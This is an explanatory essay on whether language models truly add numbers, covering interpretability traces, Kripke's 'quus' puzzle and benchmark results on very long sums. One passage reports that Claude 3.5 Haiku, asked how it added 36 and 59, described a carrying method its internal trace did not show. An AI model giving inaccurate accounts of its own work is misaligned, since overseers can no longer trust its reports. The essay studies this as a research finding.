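
| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures |
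| State of the world | Different things, through facts about them | The link between the bridge and San Francisco, or Othello-GPT's record of the board |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A circuit (a group of parts that carry out one computation) for adding numbers |

Researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. But as with the "rabbit" features, strengthening a feature that represents only the phrase might have had the same effect. The feature also responds to photographs and to paraphrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", which is better evidence that it represents a concept.

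The mechanisms for all three kinds of understanding work alongside much cruder ones, a combination Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". Training does little to limit how many mechanisms a model develops for a task, and the model runs them in parallel with little central control. For example, to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one path that raises the probability of sports in general and another that links Jordan to basketball.

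Researchers have found a circuit in language models that follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms, which respond to how plausible the statements are, can override it. Models are therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit. In another experiment, Jack Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that matter for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text in front of it. Its memorised material and more general methods were therefore at least partly separate.

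Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely on heuristics too, but argue that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They doubt that models do this, and conclude that models deserve less trust. The warning is fair, but the contrast may be too sharp for models that write out their reasoning. Such a model can do a sum in two ways and compare the results, as one did with 66 + 50 in base 7.

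### What a concept of addition would have to do

"This model has a concept of addition" could mean that the model represents numbers as quantities, or that it uses a method that works for numbers of any length. These are separate abilities. A child can learn to add columns of digits without any idea that 900 is a lot, and someone who has never learned to carry may know that 36 and 59 make a bit less than a hundred.

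A method for any length also raises a philosophical problem. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply to language models a puzzle from Saul Kripke. Suppose you have only ever added numbers below 57. Kripke defines an odd operation, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Quus is a rule that matches addition on every sum you have done but gives 5 for 68 and 57. If a sceptic claims that you meant quus all along, your past answers don't refute her. In the same way, no finite list of correct sums shows that a model follows the rule for addition rather than one that gives wrong answers somewhere beyond the list.

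*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) proves a version of this for models that read their own earlier steps, as reasoning models do. Such a model might add correctly, except that each step it writes slightly raises the score of a wrong answer. In short sums the effect is too small to change the answer, but in a long enough sum the wrong answer scores highest. For any finite set of tests, one can construct a model of this kind that passes them all and fails on a longer sum.

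The proof does not show that such models are likely, and no person could pass the equivalent test. But it does mean that a claim about adding numbers of any length needs evidence about how the model computes its answers, as well as evidence that the answers are right.

Mohsenvand also built an addition system for which a finite test is enough. A small language model receives one column at a time, with two digits and a possible carry, and outputs the result. Ordinary software then moves to the next column. Only 242 different columns are possible (two carry states, and eleven possibilities for each digit, including a blank). If the model gets all of them right, the system adds numbers of any length correctly, as long as the software works.

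A general method can therefore include memorisation. Schoolbook addition combines a small memorised table with a procedure for using it. In this system, the model supplies the table and the software supplies most of the procedure.

### Accuracy by number length

There are only 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so a model could easily have memorised every sum of that size. The number of pairs of numbers with exactly d digits is:

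(9 × 10^(d−1))²

There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. For seven-digit numbers there are 8.1 × 10^13, more than twenty times the number of tokens in PaLM 2's training text. A model that reliably adds random ten-digit numbers can't be looking up whole sums.

On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand gave ten language models twenty sums at each of five lengths. The models in this selection wrote out their reasoning and had no tools:

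| Digits in each number | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs, roughly | 10^20 | 10^60 | 10^200 | 10^600 | 10^2000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 20 | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

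Many of the failures at the right of the table are weak evidence about concepts. Seventeen of DeepSeek's eighteen failures at 1,000 digits happened because the model reached its output limit. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished their wrong answers, which differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits. Even so, getting 17 out of 20 sums right at 1,000 digits would require an accuracy of about 99.98 per cent per column if errors were independent. But twenty sums is a small sample. A model with a 14 per cent chance of failing each sum would still get all twenty right about one time in twenty.

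Older models did much worse when researchers asked for just the answer. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others on 100 sums of each length from 1 to 100 digits. Most models made some errors at 20 digits, and accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 63 to 92 per cent of the errors made by the three models named here.

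One was misalignment, in which a model adds digits from the wrong columns. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which fits the way its tokenizer groups digits in threes. The other was the "close carry". In 32 + 47, the last digits add up to 9, so there is nothing to carry, but a model may carry anyway and answer 89. In 33 + 47 they add up to 10, and a model may fail to carry and answer 70. If a model makes this mistake with probability p at each close carry, and a sum has n of them, then:

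probability of no close-carry error = (1 − p)^n

Bie and colleagues found that this simple formula often came close to the models' behaviour. About a fifth of columns involve a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has around fifteen of them. If p is 2 per cent, the model avoids the error in 74 per cent of such sums.

Errors that cluster where a column adds up to 9 or 10 suggest that the model estimates whether there is a carry and sometimes misjudges close cases. Someone who occasionally forgets to carry should do so as often when a column adds up to 17 as when it adds up to 10. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a similar explanation by Wen and colleagues, in which noise pushes an internal carry signal across a digit boundary. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that a model's activations group by answer digit, and that each group subdivides by the incoming carry. A column method needs this kind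 of information, even if the model uses it imperfectly.

### Failure beyond the training lengths

Barman and colleagues found that each model was almost perfect at adding numbers up to the longest length it had trained on, but that accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. Six published methods for helping models generalise often moved the point of collapse but did not remove it. Barman and colleagues conclude that the models had learned regularities tied to the training data, since a system that followed the rule should get worse gradually.

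This is good evidence that those models had not learned a method that works for all lengths. It is weaker evidence that they had learned nothing like addition, because a model could add each column correctly but lose track of which digits belong together at unfamiliar positions. A tester could check this by helping the model line up the digits.

Such networks can learn to add, so the failure doesn't come from a basic inability to do so. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small network trained on addition, whose method the researchers verified completely. When they built it into a larger network and trained the larger one to subtract as well, it reused much of the addition circuit.

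In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote addition circuits directly into the parameters of small language models. The agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits, but the altered models answered every test sum correctly for numbers of up to 30 digits. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model lost accuracy as numbers grew longer, even after ordinary further training on the same practice material.

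The altered models also provide a real example of Kripke's problem. In the sum 4,444,445 + 5,555,555, a carry from the last column has to pass through six columns that each add up to 9. According to the agent's reports, the circuit can fail when there are five to eight such columns in a row, depending on the version. Only about one in 4,000 random 30-digit sums contains a run of five, so a test with 100 sums at each length will probably miss the flaw. The researchers knew about it because the agent could describe the mechanism.

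### Adding on a circle

In 2023, another group led by Neel Nanda trained a tiny network that provides the clearest case of a general method replacing memorised answers. The network learned addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13.

As Beckmann and Queloz explain, the network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

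cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It uses this and the matching formula for the sine to give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is highest, at 1, when c is correct. With one frequency, though, some wrong answers score almost as well, so the network adds up the scores for five. Two frequencies are enough to show why this helps with 55 + 71:

| Possible answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 40 | Total |
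|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 (0.998) | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.58 |

The first frequency hardly distinguishes 13 from 14, and the second hardly distinguishes 13 from 30, but together they favour the correct answer clearly.

The network memorised answers before it learned this method. Its training was a case of grokking: accuracy on new sums stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training data and then rose to almost 100 per cent. The researchers tested copies of the network from different points in training, disabling the trigonometric circuit in one test and everything else in another. They found that the network built the circuit, a general method, while it still held the memorised answers, and then lost those answers. This loss depended on a training penalty that pushes parameters towards zero.

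This is very strong evidence of a general method for the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, though the network cannot take 114 as input. *Assign and Add* (2026) found the same periodic method in another small network, which applied it to both numbers and variables that stood for numbers. But these networks, like Othello-GPT, were trained almost entirely on a single task.

### Helices and heuristics

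Larger language models use periodic patterns as well. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that the layers that process each token separately mainly estimated how large the answer was, while the attention layers mainly computed facts such as whether it was odd or even.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. In its simplest form, the helix gives each number three coordinates:

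a → (a, cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10))

The first coordinate grows with the number. The other two go round a circle once each time the number increases by ten, so 36 and 96 are far apart along the spring but at the same point of the circle. A fuller version has several circles with different periods. Interventions showed that the models rely strongly on the helix when they add and subtract. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* traces some parts of GPT-J, an open model from 2021, that turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and others that use this new helix to produce the answer.

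*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, describes a "bag of heuristics" instead. They mainly studied Llama models, which treat a number of up to three digits as one token and so must produce the whole answer at once. They found many neurons that each follow a narrow rule. One, for example, favours answers between 4 and 6 and answers that match the pattern "005". Bie and colleagues summarise the finding as several independent, flawed mechanisms that each push the model towards the right answer.

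The two descriptions may be compatible. A neuron that favours answers ending in 5 could be responding to a position on the ten-step circle, and one that favours answers from 80 to 100 could be responding to a position along the length of the helix. Whether the neurons all depend on one shared representation of the number is still an open question. Researchers could test this by moving a number one step along the helix and checking whether all the rules shift together. Any rules that still responded to the old number would be getting their information elsewhere.

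*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found some evidence that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition mechanism for hours, days and months. The researchers isolated 28 neurons that contribute to it. To find the month six months after August, the model would add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to 2, which is February. A model that had only learned which month names occur near one another would not need to compute 14. The result comes from one model and may not hold for others.

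### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, reports the same kind of combination in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

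Neither path is enough alone, but together they give the exact answer whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from it. If the estimate were 89 when the correct answer was 95, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85. A person who forgot to carry the 1 would also write 85, so this mistake wouldn't show which method the model used. Sums with nothing to carry are more informative, because forgetting to carry can't explain a wrong answer. For example, if a model's estimate for 32 + 41 were 79, it would answer 83 instead of 73.

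The path for the last digit relies on memorised pairs of digits. But the feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in texts without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped the model predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

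This is better evidence for a concept than a correct sum would be, because the same internal state supplies the last digit in every text, even though the words around the numbers have little in common. The evidence covers only last digits, though, and the researchers did not work out how the model detects that such a text calls for addition.

When asked how it had got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The trace showed no sign of these steps. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own internal method for doing them.

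The false explanation is evidence that the model can't report its own method, but hardly any evidence about whether it has a concept of addition. People can't observe how they recall that 6 and 9 make 15 either. Likewise, a model that explains carrying perfectly has not shown that it carries. But if a model writes out the columns before it answers, the later digits may depend on the written carries. A tester can check this by changing one carry and seeing whether the rest of the sum changes to match.

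### Does a model have a concept of addition?

The answer depends on the model and on which part of addition we mean. The mid-sized models and Claude 3.5 Haiku have internal states that carry information about numbers, and their answers change as expected when researchers change those states, which supports the concept hypothesis for short sums. The estimate of size is the less exact part of the method, but it is the closest to a concept of quantity. The exact last digit comes from a table that would work equally well if the digits were meaningless symbols.

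| Claim | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Models look up whole sums | Possible for two-digit numbers, ruled out as a general explanation for ten digits or more | For two digits, a trace that showed a separate memorised answer for each pair |
| Models represent how large numbers are | Well supported in several mid-sized models | Finding that a change to the size coordinate affects answers no more than a random change does |
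| One representation serves many contexts | Supported in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B, for a few kinds of text | Interventions that work on written sums but fail in most other texts |
| Large models add in one step with a single general algorithm | Not supported, since the traces show partial rules working in parallel | A circuit that still adds correctly when researchers disable everything else |
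| Reasoning models have a method for any length | Plausible, given their accuracy at 300 and 1,000 digits, but unproven | For: a verified account of how the model lines up columns and passes on carries. Against: repeated failures on short sums with long runs of carries |

The evidence for the last claim is entirely behavioural. The models that added 1,000-digit numbers in October 2026 are much newer than the models researchers have traced. They also wrote out their work, while the traced models answered in one step. The newer models may still estimate sizes and look up last digits within each written step, or they may have learned a tidier method.
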